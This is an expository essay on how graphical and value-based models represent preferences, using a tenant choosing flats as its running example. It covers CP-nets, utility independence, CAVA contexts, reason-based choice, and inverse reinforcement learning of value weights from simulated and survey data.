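Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, imagine someone with a utility of 5 for being healthy and wealthy, 2 for being only healthy, 1 for being only wealthy and 0 for being neither. Dividing by 5 gives k₁ = 0.4 for health and k₂ = 0.2 for wealth, and the remaining 0.4 is the extra value of having both together. A gamble that makes all four combinations equally likely has an expected utility of 2, while a coin toss between having both and having neither has an expected utility of 2.5. An additive model would rate the two gambles equally, because each offers an even chance of health and an even chance of wealth. Engel and Wellman (2008), in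 *CUI Networks*, change the utilities to 4 for both and 3 for wealth alone, which makes health and wealth substitutes. The gamble over all four combinations is then better than the coin toss, by 2.25 to 2.

As long as k₁ and k₂ lie between 0 and 1, improving one feature always raises utility, though by varying amounts. The formula therefore can't describe a tenant who would like a balcony on a quiet street but dislike one on a loud street.

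### A balcony only if the street is quiet

A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, can describe her preferences without numbers. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) defines it as a directed graph whose nodes are features. An arrow from street noise to balcony makes noise a *parent* of balcony, which means that her preference about the balcony may depend on the noise. She ranks each feature's states once for every combination of its parents' states, all else being equal.

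Suppose someone choosing a home prefers a quiet street to a loud one. On a quiet street she wants a balcony, but on a loud street she would rather not have one, because the door would let in traffic noise. These three preferences rank all four combinations of street and balcony.

| Rank | Street | Balcony | Preference it goes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiet | Yes | None |
| 2 | Quiet | No | The one about the balcony |
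| 3 | Loud | No | The one about the street |
| 4 | Loud | Yes | Both |

The first combination beats the second, and the third beats the fourth, because of what she said about balconies. The second beats the third because neither flat has a balcony and she prefers quiet when everything else is equal.

In the ranking, getting the wrong street is worse for the tenant than getting the wrong balcony option, although she never stated that priority. Boutilier and colleagues find the same effect, which they call somewhat surprising, in a dinner example where the choice of soup determines which wine goes with it. The preference for a parent feature takes priority over the preference for its child, so someone who draws an arrow only to record a dependence also ranks the two features for the tenant.

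In return, she has far fewer questions to answer. Ten features with two states each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but if no feature has more than two parents, she makes at most four comparisons per feature, or 40 in all.

Indifference can make preferences contradictory. Suppose she doesn't mind whether the walls are white or grey, but wants the curtains to match. If "doesn't mind" means all else being equal, then white walls with white curtains are better than white walls with grey curtains, which are as good as grey walls with grey curtains. Those are better than grey walls with white curtains, which are as good as the first option, white walls with white curtains. No ranking can satisfy all four statements. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating the two features as one, or drawing arrows both ways between them. However, graphs with loops may have no consistent ranking, while every CP-net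 without loops and without indifference has at least one.

### Combinations that the network leaves unranked

A CP-net has no trade-off rates. If the tenant wants less rent, a shorter journey, more space and less noise regardless of the other features, her network has no arrows. Like the value graph on its own, it leaves flats A, B and C unranked.

Arrows don't always settle every comparison. In a longer dinner example, Boutilier and colleagues describe a diner who prefers meat to fish as the main course. He prefers fish soup if the main course is meat and vegetable soup if it is fish, with white wine for fish soup and red for vegetable soup. These preferences settle 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners. They don't settle whether he would prefer meat with vegetable soup and white wine, which violates his preferences about soup and wine, or fish with vegetable soup and red wine, which violates only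 his preference about the main course. In the network, violating a preference about a parent feature is worse than violating one about its child, but the network doesn't determine whether one violation at the parent is worse than two further down.

McGeachie (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, shows that a single all-else-equal preference applies to few comparisons. A student who prefers a tutor with an A in software engineering can use that preference to choose between two tutors who are otherwise the same. The preference doesn't settle the choice if the tutors also differ in whether they have a degree or are free on Tuesdays. McGeachie gives a method for turning a set of such preferences into a utility function, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

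Finding the best combination is easy. One starts with the features that have no parents, gives each its preferred state, and works down the arrows. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of features. The same method works when someone has already fixed some of the states. In one application Boutilier and colleagues describe, a physician states how the X-rays, scans and notes in a medical record should appear together. When a reader opens or hides some of them, the software rearranges the rest as well as the change allows.

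A tenant with a list of real flats has a harder problem, because the best combination probably isn't on the market and she has to compare the flats that are. To show that one flat is better than another, she has to start with the worse one and change one feature at a time, making each imaginary flat better than the last, until she reaches the better one. With 20 two-state features, there are over a million combinations to search. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports a proof by Domshlak and Brafman that this problem is NP-hard even without loops, although some special cases are easier. NP-hardness means that no known method is fast in every case, but a tenant with four features would have no trouble.

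### Graphs that save questions about utility

When gambles or trade-offs matter, the tenant needs a utility function, and other graphs can reduce the work of finding one. In Bacchus and Grove's graph, the lines between features have no direction. A missing line between two features represents *conditional additive independence*, which means that once all the other features are fixed, she doesn't care whether good states of the two tend to occur together.

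Suppose that how much she wants a balcony depends on the noise and also on the floor area, since a large flat makes a balcony less necessary. Nothing else interacts. The graph then has two lines, from balcony to noise and from balcony to floor area, and her utility has the form

U = f₁(rent) + f₂(travel time) + f₃(noise, balcony) + f₄(floor area, balcony)

If the balcony has two states and the other four features have ten each, a full table would have 20,000 entries. The four smaller tables have 10 + 10 + 20 + 20 = 60. Bacchus and Grove prove that every utility function has a graph that shows exactly its conditional additive independences, and that the sum needs one term for each group of features that are all linked to one another and that no other feature could join.

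The graph doesn't always show when a simpler structure is possible, though. If three features interact only in pairs, all three are linked, and the graph suggests one table for all of them. With ten states per feature, that table has 1,000 entries, when three tables of 100 would be enough. Bacchus and Grove define a more general kind of independence that covers this case, but they doubt that people could find it by direct questioning.

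Engel and Wellman use a weaker condition, *conditional utility independence*, which can hold in one direction only. Their example concerns health, wealth and where to live. For someone at top fitness, the utilities are:

| | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 12 | 10 |
| Medium income | 6 | 6 |
| Poor | 3 | 4 |

She prefers the city if she is rich and the countryside if she is poor, so her preference for location depends on her wealth. But each countryside figure is two thirds of the matching city figure, plus 2, so she ranks gambles on wealth the same way in both places. For example, she prefers a coin toss between rich and poor to a medium income, by 7.5 to 6 in the city and by 7 to 6 in the countryside.

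In general, if x doesn't affect how she ranks gambles on Y once Z is fixed, then

U(x, Y, Z) = f(x, Z) + g(x, Z) × U(x⁰, Y, Z)

where x⁰ is a reference state of x and g is positive. In the table, x is location, Y is wealth, Z is health and x⁰ is the city, so the countryside has f = 2 and g = 2/3. The factor g shows how x and Y interact. If x⁰ is the worst state of x, a g above 1 means that they are complements, a g below 1 that they are substitutes, and a g of exactly 1 that their contributions simply add up. One can estimate g by asking the tenant what she would pay for the same improvement under two states of x. If she would pay €60 a month for a quieter street with a balcony and €40 without one, g is 1.5.

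Engel and Wellman arrange these conditions in a directed graph without loops, where each feature needs only the functions f and g of itself and its parents. They try it on a company choosing procurement software by nine features, such as support for bids on bundles of goods. Six of the features interact with one another, so Bacchus and Grove's graph would need a function of all six, which has 15,625 entries if each feature has five grades. Engel and Wellman's network needs functions of at most four features, with at most 625 entries each. However, they drew the network's arrows from their own knowledge of the field and didn't test whether buyers agree with them.

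Facts about the world can also link features, whether or not preferences do. *Directed expected utility networks* (Leonelli and Smith, 2016) shows both kinds of link in one graph, with solid arrows for probability and dashed arrows for utility. In its example, on household food security, illness from poor food can make a child fail tests, and both illness and failure can lead to social unrest, so solid arrows join all three. The only dashed arrow runs from health to education, because experts thought that the utility of given test results depends on how many people are in hospital with malnutrition. Most methods for influence diagrams assume that payoffs add up, so they would leave out this dependence.

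For these three concerns, an analyst needs one utility curve for health, one for unrest and two for education (one with health at its best, the other with health at its worst). She also needs a utility for each of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of best and worst states. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so Leonelli and Smith's approach reduces the number of curves she needs but not the number of these utilities.

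### What a value graph leaves out

In a value graph, noise and balcony would both have arrows to comfort, whether the tenant adds the two scores, wants both or neither, or wants the balcony only on a quiet street. In a CP-net, by contrast, an arrow from noise to balcony shows that the tenant's wish for a balcony may depend on noise. It doesn't mean that noise is part of a balcony or causes one.

Grouping features under values doesn't show which features interact. Floor area and quiet both contribute to comfort, but their contributions may simply add up. Travel time and quiet serve different values, yet a tenant may want a short journey only if the home is quiet enough for her to sleep.

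CAVA doesn't allow arrows between features, and its rankings of a feature's states are unconditional. To include the balcony, someone could merge it with noise into a single feature with four states and rank those directly. This works for two small features, but it loses the compactness of the other graphs.

### The sprinkler in the rain

CAVA, the framework of McKinlay and colleagues, does allow conditions on the model as a whole. A *context* has a set of conditions, such as "it is raining", and a list of changes that apply when all the conditions are true. The changes can add or remove options, features, values, influences and rankings, or alter an entry in the outcome function. In Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy, by comparison, a new context can change only the importance of the nodes.

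If two contexts conflict, the more specific one prevails, which is the one that has all of the other's conditions and at least one more. The default context has no conditions, so every other context overrides it. But suppose one context puts conservation first in a drought, and another puts functioning first when the garden has new seedlings. In a drought with new seedlings, both apply and neither is more specific. McKinlay and colleagues don't allow the two to be combined. A third context for droughts with new seedlings would override each of them, but the definition applies to every pair of contexts, so the designer would also have to leave out the first two.

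By default, the sprinkler switches on because functioning ranks above conservation. The rain context sets the garden's state to "watered" even if the sprinkler stays off, and removes the ranking at the root. Staying off then serves functioning as well as switching on does, and serves conservation better. The acceptable arguments are On/garden, Off/garden and Off/water. Staying off is sceptically acceptable because it can replace switching on in On/garden, but switching on is only credulously acceptable because it can't replace staying off in Off/water.

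When it rains, the garden is watered either way, so On/garden and Off/garden tie. Under the printed definition, tied arguments attack each other, although McKinlay and colleagues write that On/garden doesn't attack Off/garden here. The verdict is the same with or without these attacks, because each argument survives by attacking back.

Making the two changes separately shows what each contributes.

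| Change in the rain | Acceptable arguments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The fact and the ranking | On/garden, Off/garden, Off/water | Staying off is ideal |
| The fact only | On/garden, Off/garden | Both options are ideal |
| The ranking only | On/garden, Off/water | Both are worth considering, neither is ideal |

In the second row, the model treats both options as ideal, even though the garden will be wet either way and switching the sprinkler on wastes water. This happens because CAVA doesn't let a lower-ranked value break a tie. McKinlay and colleagues say they remove the ranking because one shouldn't assume functioning is necessary compared to conservation when the rain will water the garden anyway. But the owner can care just as much about a healthy garden when it rains. An additive model can use the same weights in both cases, 0.6 for functioning and 0.4 for conservation. In dry weather,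 switching on scores 0.6 against 0.4 for staying off. In the rain, staying off scores 1 against 0.6 for switching on, because the garden gets watered either way.

### A change in what matters or in how much

Franz Dietrich and Christian List's *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2014) explains a choice by separately describing two things that a context in CAVA can change together: which properties the agent cares about, called the *motivationally salient* ones, and how she cares about them, called her fundamental preference relation. Their *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (2016) adds that the context can affect a choice by changing which properties are salient, or because the salient properties themselves refer to the context.

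Framing is an example of the first. A tenant may think about different properties of the same flat depending on whether its advertisement mentions the ten-minute journey or the tram under the window. Dietrich and List's example of the second is whether an option conforms to a social norm. Suppose someone moving into a shared flat likes space but thinks it rude to take the largest room. Offered rooms of 10 m² and 12 m², she takes the smaller one. If a 14 m² room is also free, she takes the 12 m² room. A fixed concern for space and manners explains both choices, although no fixed ranking of the rooms can.

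Their earlier paper *Where do preferences come from?* (2013) gives two axioms for an agent whose salient properties can change:

1. If two options have the same salient properties, she is indifferent between them.
2. If more properties become salient, but neither of two options has any of the new ones, her preference between those two options stays the same.

The theorem is that her preferences satisfy both axioms exactly when they all come from a single, unchanging way of comparing bundles of properties. It assumes that if any two sets of properties could each be salient, the properties they share could also be the salient set.

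An unchanging comparison satisfies both axioms. Conversely, suppose the same two bundles of salient properties come up in two contexts, perhaps in different flats. From each context, we can drop any salient property that isn't salient in the other. Neither flat being compared in that context has the dropped properties, so by the second axiom the preference between them stays the same. The same properties are now salient in both contexts, so by the first axiom flats with the same bundle are interchangeable. The preference between the two bundles must therefore be the same in both contexts.

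The second axiom gives a way to test the explanation. Suppose a tenant prefers a quiet flat to a central one, and then starts to care about gardens. If neither flat has a garden, her preference should stay the same. If it reverses, either some other property has become salient or she now weighs quiet against centrality differently. Dietrich and List's model rules out this change in weighting.

The model still allows for interaction because it compares whole bundles. A tenant may rank quiet with a balcony above a central location with a balcony, but rank a central location above quiet when neither flat has one. If both flats have balconies and balconies become salient to her, her preference can reverse even though she still compares bundles in the same way.

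The owner's choice about the sprinkler can change with the weather even if their motivation stays the same. Suppose the salient properties are "the garden gets watered" and "no water is used". In dry weather, switching the sprinkler on has only the first property and leaving it off has only the second, and the owner prefers the first. In the rain, switching it on still has only the first property, but leaving it off has both. An owner who prefers both properties to the first alone will leave it off.

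### When a context explains a choice

A model with enough contexts can reproduce any series of choices, because its designer can define a separate context for each choice and give it whatever ranking produces the observed choice. Such a model is compatible with any behavior, so it doesn't explain why the agent chose as she did. Models that use salient properties can have the same problem, since the designer can always claim that a new property became salient when the agent made a surprising choice.

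A context is more convincing if someone can tell whether its conditions hold without looking at the choice, and if its changes still give sensible results in new cases. The two changes in the rain context differ on the second test. Suppose the plants are under a glass roof and stay dry when it rains. A designer corrects the fact by adding a more specific context that sets the plants' state to "not watered" if the sprinkler stays off. The ranking at the root is still missing because the rain context removed it, so the model now rates both options as worth considering and neither as ideal, although the plants are as dry as on any sunny day. With the additive weights, correcting the fact is enough to switch the sprinkler on. The rain explains why the garden is wet, but removing the ranking, which fails under the roof, was a patch for how CAVA handles ties.

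When a circumstance affects priorities, a model can treat it as a feature that has the same state for every option and interacts with the other features. A tenant's working hours can be a condition of a CAVA context because they are the same whichever flat she takes, but street noise can't be one when it varies from flat to flat. In a CP-net, the working hours would be a parent of the features whose ranking they affect, and in a utility function they would change how much a given improvement is worth.

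When the tenant starts working nights, her model might need either kind of change. If a good sleep is still worth €10 to her, she only needs to replace night noise with daytime noise, because she now sleeps during the day. If her new job is driving an ambulance, where a bad sleep puts patients at risk, she may be willing to pay €25 for a good one. Someone who saw only that she had started looking for flats on quieter streets couldn't tell whether the noise measure or the value she puts on sleep had changed.

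## What choices reveal about the graph

A letting agent who watches a tenant look at flats sees what she chooses but not why. The models described so far use her values to predict which flat suits her. The agent has to work backwards from her choices to infer what comfort means to her in terms of a flat's features, and how much weight she gives it relative to thrift. He can't recover all of this, however many choices he sees.

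### Two graphs that fit every choice

The thrifty tenant's three values give weights of 0.4 for cost, 0.3 for travel time, and 0.15 each for floor area and quiet. Suppose a second tenant has only two values, thrift and home life. She works in the centre and wants to be home early, so travel time gets half the weight within home life, and floor area and quiet get a quarter each.

| Feature | Thrift 0.4, fun 0.3, comfort 0.3 | Thrift 0.4, home life 0.6 |
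|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Travel time | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Floor area | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 |
| Quiet | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 |

The two tenants give every possible flat the same total, so they make the same choices. An observer could work out all four feature weights exactly and still not know which graph belongs to which tenant. Four features can be grouped in 15 ways, and each grouping gives a graph that fits those choices, as long as each value's weight is the sum of the weights below it.

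Grouping can affect choices if a value is more than the sum of its features. Suppose the first tenant finds a flat comfortable only if it is both large and quiet. Her choices would then show that floor area and quiet interact, but not that they belong to the same value, because features that serve different values can interact too.

### Features that move together

An observer may be unable to infer even the feature weights from choices. For each of flats A, B and C, the scores for travel time and quiet add up to 1, so lowering both weights by the same amount doesn't change the difference in value between any two flats.

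| Weights for cost, travel time, floor area, quiet | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.400 | 0.275 |

Each total falls by 0.1, so the second set of weights explains any choice among these flats, or among lotteries over them, as well as the first does. But the two sets describe different people, since a decibel is worth €11.25 a month under the first set and €3.75 under the second.

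A single choice reveals even less. Flat A is best for the tenant who gives thrift a weight of 0.4. It is also best for one who gives thrift 0.2 and comfort 0.6, if she divides comfort evenly between space and quiet. Someone who knows only that a tenant chose Flat A can't tell whether thrift or comfort matters more to that tenant.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Computer scientists call a version of this task *inverse reinforcement learning*. A *reward function* gives a number to each action in each situation, and the observer assumes that the agent maximises the total. The observer sees the agent's policy, or samples of it, and tries to infer the reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

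That set always contains some useless members. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything an agent might do. Martin notes in lecture slides that multiplying all rewards by five leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

The factor of five doesn't matter because it never changes which option is better. Other differences matter when the options change. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of an agent who can choose a, b or c and always chooses a. Any reward function that ranks a first fits these choices, whether it ranks b above c or c above b. Similarly, an observer who has only seen the tenant prefer flat A doesn't know which flat she would take if someone else rented A first.

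Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms arrive at a single reward function by adding a criterion, such as making the observed behaviour as likely as possible or keeping the function simple. The criterion may be sensible, but it comes from the designer and is not evidence about the agent.

### Learning the measures, then the weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, whose car-route example showed how a total can depend on units, reduce the ambiguity by asking for information beyond choices. Their method has two stages and starts with a list of value names that someone has to supply.

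In the first stage, people compare *trajectories*, or sequences of situations and actions, with respect to one value at a time. They might compare two car journeys for sustainability alone. Each comparison gets a number y between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means a tie and a number near 1 means that the first trajectory is much better. If A is the measure of the value, then

y = e^A(first) / (e^A(first) + e^A(second))

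The formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which usually gives the probability that someone prefers the first item but here expresses how much better that item is. A neural network then learns a measure that reproduces the comparisons as closely as possible, and the process repeats for the next value.

The city route, for example, scored −1.8 for efficiency and the highway −2.1, so y is about 0.57. For sustainability, the scores were −2.0 and −1.2, so y is about 0.31. The difference between two scores can be recovered from y as ln(y/(1 − y)), which gives about 0.3 for efficiency and −0.8 for sustainability. The comparisons therefore determine the differences between the routes' scores but not where the scale starts, which doesn't matter because adding the same constant to every route's score never changes their order.

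Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that perfect learning recovers the scores up to such a constant if a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories. This result covers only the trajectories that people compared. If the measure is a weighted sum of p features, p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover it for all others too. With four features, five flats would be enough, but not if travel time and quiet add up to 1 for every flat, because the comparisons would then have the same gap as the choices.

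Few people can say that one route is better than another to the degree 0.57. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could instead rate each trajectory on a scale, for example from 1 to 10, and that these ratings could replace A in the formula. Differences between routes would then be measured in rating points. If people spread their ratings twice as widely for sustainability as for efficiency, every difference in sustainability would look twice as large, and a driver's estimated weight for sustainability relative to efficiency would be half what it should be.

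The second stage uses one agent's behaviour to find her weights:

1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Combine the measures with these weights into a single reward function.
3. Work out how an agent with this reward function would behave.
4. Compare how often she would take each action in each situation with how often the real agent does.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and repeat.

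### Simulated firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents, whose true weights they knew. In one simulation, firefighters respond to a fire in a tall building and weigh two values. *Professionalism* means following good practice, such as having the right equipment before containing the fire. *Proximity* means saving as many lives as possible whatever the danger. Evacuating people from an intense fire in an unfamiliar building serves proximity but may violate professionalism.

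The simulation has 1,200 possible situations and seven actions. For each value, the network learned from 10,000 comparisons between trajectories of 50 actions each. The researchers then combined the learned measures using six sets of weights and checked 1,000 random pairs of trajectories. The learned measures ranked 98.7% to 99.5% of the pairs the same way as the true measures.

The algorithm was even better at finding the weights. For a firefighter with weights of 0.2 for professionalism and 0.8 for proximity, it found 0.201 and 0.800, and no weight was off by more than 0.002.

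These conditions favoured the algorithm. It got the exact frequencies of each firefighter's actions, which a real observer would have to estimate from a limited sample. The firefighters also chose partly at random, taking better actions more often, and the algorithm assumed the same rule that generated this randomness, whereas the rule behind real firefighters' mistakes isn't known. With the rule known, how often a firefighter takes the second-best action shows how close that action came to the best.

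The other simulation has drivers crossing part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. They care about sustainability (less fuel), comfort (which is lower on faster roads) and efficiency (less time). Each value depends on a single feature, and the network learned the three measures almost perfectly from 7,000 comparisons each. The algorithm then found weights that reproduced every driver's routes exactly, apart from ties. Some of the weights were still wrong:

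| True weights for sustainability, comfort, efficiency | Learned weights | Random pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The driver in the first row doesn't care about fuel, yet she appears to give it a weight of about 0.15. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that cars use less fuel on faster roads, so a route that saves time usually saves fuel as well. A preference for saving time therefore looks like a preference for saving fuel. The drivers also always took their best route, so their choices didn't show how close the alternatives came.

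The error doesn't harm route predictions on the same roads. It would matter if the city opened a fast road over a steep hill, where saving time uses more fuel. A route planner using the learned weights could then send the first driver the long way round to save fuel, which she doesn't care about.

### What 388 train travellers showed

Simulated agents have the kind of values their designers gave them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to real people's choices, using a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each chose nine times between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains.

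The values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The method assumes that everyone shares the same measure of each value but that groups of people give the values different weights. It sorts the travellers into groups, finds the weights that best fit each group, reassigns anyone who fits another group better, and repeats.

Nobody had asked the travellers what they meant by comfort. The researchers assumed that a route was more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28% of pairs where one route was better on only one of these measures, they made no assumption about which route was more comfortable.

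With a single group, comfort got a weight of 0.99, and time and cost got almost none. The researchers suspect that this happened because they had left some pairs open. The model's measure of comfort could use time and cost wherever that helped to predict choices, as long as it gave the required answers for the other 72% of pairs. When a value is loosely defined, its weight can include the influence of other values, so this result doesn't show that Swiss travellers ignore ticket prices.

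The researchers also varied how strictly the model had to respect the definitions:

| How the model learned | Weights for time, cost, comfort | Choices matched | Agreement with the definitions of time, cost, comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures first, then weights | Not reported | 75.0% | 100% for each |
| Both together, definitions first | 0, 0, 0.99 | 80.7% | 100% for each |
| Both together, definitions enforced weakly | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 | 89.5% | 64%, 90%, 95% |
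| No values at all | None | 96.4% | About 50% or less |

In the third row, the model matches more choices and gives cost a plausible weight, but it rates the slower train as more time-efficient in over a third of the pairs. The same choices yield very different weights depending on how tightly the meanings of abstract values such as time efficiency are constrained.

Learning both together beats learning the measures first because the definitions here give only an order, without amounts. An example adapted from the paper shows why this matters. Train X is the fastest and least comfortable, train Y is the slowest and most comfortable, and train Z is in between on both. A traveller prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Two sets of scores respect the order on each value:

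| | Speed | Comfort | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Z, first version | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Z, second version | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.46 |

The first version of Z puts the trains in her order. No weights can do so with the second version, because Z's scores are exactly 30% of X's plus 70% of Y's. Z's total therefore always lies between the totals for X and Y, so Z can't come last when she prefers X to Y. An algorithm that fixed the second version before looking at her choices could not explain them. If it looks at her choices first, it can pick the right version, but it then uses her priorities to decide what the values mean, which let comfort dominate in the train data.

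With travellers divided into three groups, the model matched 84.5% of choices. About 262 travellers gave comfort nearly all the weight, 88 gave time a weight of 0.70, and 38 gave cost a weight of 0.89. The researchers chose three groups by judgement, although two groups did better on their own index.

The survey also recorded why people were travelling, which the model did not use. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but 9% of the whole sample, which is about 20 people instead of the expected 8. This is good evidence that the group reflects something real. Shoppers made up 16% of the cost group and 8% of the sample, but this is weaker evidence because the difference is only six people instead of three.

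### Asking again during learning

A measure learned from a fixed set of comparisons can fail when an agent acts on it and reaches situations the comparisons didn't cover. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm therefore tries out behaviour as it learns and asks the agents to compare the results, both by each value and overall.

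In a smaller firefighter simulation with 15 agents, the new method matched 96.8% of the agents' overall preferences in a test set, against 91.5% for the method with fixed comparisons. The gap in behaviour was far larger. The researchers calculated the largest loss, under any weighting of the values, from following the learned policies instead of the best ones. It was about 47 points with fixed comparisons and below 0.2 with new questions. So a model can rank nine pairs in ten correctly and still lead to very poor actions. Some of the improvement may come simply from having more comparisons.

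In some runs, the algorithm found two groups that ranked trajectories differently but had the same best policy. Members of the two groups would have behaved identically, so only their answers to questions distinguished them.

### When the assumptions fail

All three papers assume that people mean roughly the same thing by each value. The two uHelp communities, which have different ideas of fairness, show that this assumption can fail. An observer will then mistake a difference in meaning for a difference in priority. Suppose a tenant gives thrift a weight of 0.4 and comfort 0.3, but comfort means only quiet to her. She would pay €450 a month to go from 60 dB to 40 dB. An observer who thinks comfort is half space and half quiet would have to give comfort a weight of 0.6 to explain that price, twice the true figure. If he sees only choices between large and small flats, he will conclude that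 she doesn't care about comfort at all.

The next assumption is that people choose by a weighted sum of values, and the train data are evidence against it. The model without values matched 96.4% of choices, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighting of simple values. That conclusion may be too strong. Every traveller saw different pairs of routes, so a flexible network could have memorised some of the answers, and the researchers don't report how well the models predict choices held back from training. The result does show that these three values, as defined and with fixed weights, leave out a good deal of the information in the choices. A single set of weights also couldn't represent a driver who wants speed on the motorway and low emissions near houses, an example from the paper on agents.

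The method also assumes that an agent chooses by the listed values and uses other considerations only to break ties. If a tenant takes flat B because its landlord allows dogs, an observer whose model has no feature for dogs will wrongly attribute her choice to the short journey. He will make a similar mistake if she has never heard of flat C and he treats her not choosing it as evidence of what she wants. When a feature is a proxy, as noise is for bad sleep, her choices reveal only the product of how much she cares about sleep and how much she believes noise affects it.

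### Evidence that separates the explanations

An observer can design new options to separate features that usually vary together. To find out whether a decibel is worth €11.25 or €3.75 to the tenant, the observer can offer her two flats that differ only in noise and rent, one of them 20 dB quieter and €150 a month more expensive. She will take the quieter flat if a decibel is worth €11.25 to her, since the 20 dB are then worth €225, but not if it is worth €3.75, since they are then worth only €75. The flats don't have to exist, although people may answer differently when they don't have to pay.

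It also helps to ask her to compare options she would never choose. Her choice of A can't show what she would do if A were gone, but asking whether she prefers B or C is enough to find out.

When someone choosing a flat compares the options by a single value, such as comfort, her answers show what she means by the word. If she says that a shorter journey doesn't make a flat more comfortable, travel time doesn't belong under comfort. But she could probably also say which flat would give her a better home life, even if she had never thought about flats that way. Her answers would give an observer a measure of home life without showing that she uses it to choose.

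For that, he has to ask for her reasons, as in a laddering interview. "I'd see my friends more" points to fun, and "I'd be home earlier" points to home life. People can invent reasons afterwards, so he might look for a change in circumstances that affects one reason and not the other. Suppose her employer lets her work from home. She should stop paying for a short journey if she wanted it to get home early, but keep paying if she wanted it to see her friends. Her choices would then distinguish two graphs that they couldn't before.

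If she does stop paying, only floor area and quiet remain under home life. Her graph then has the same shape as one with thrift and comfort, and no choice of flat will show whether she would call the second value "home life" or "comfort".
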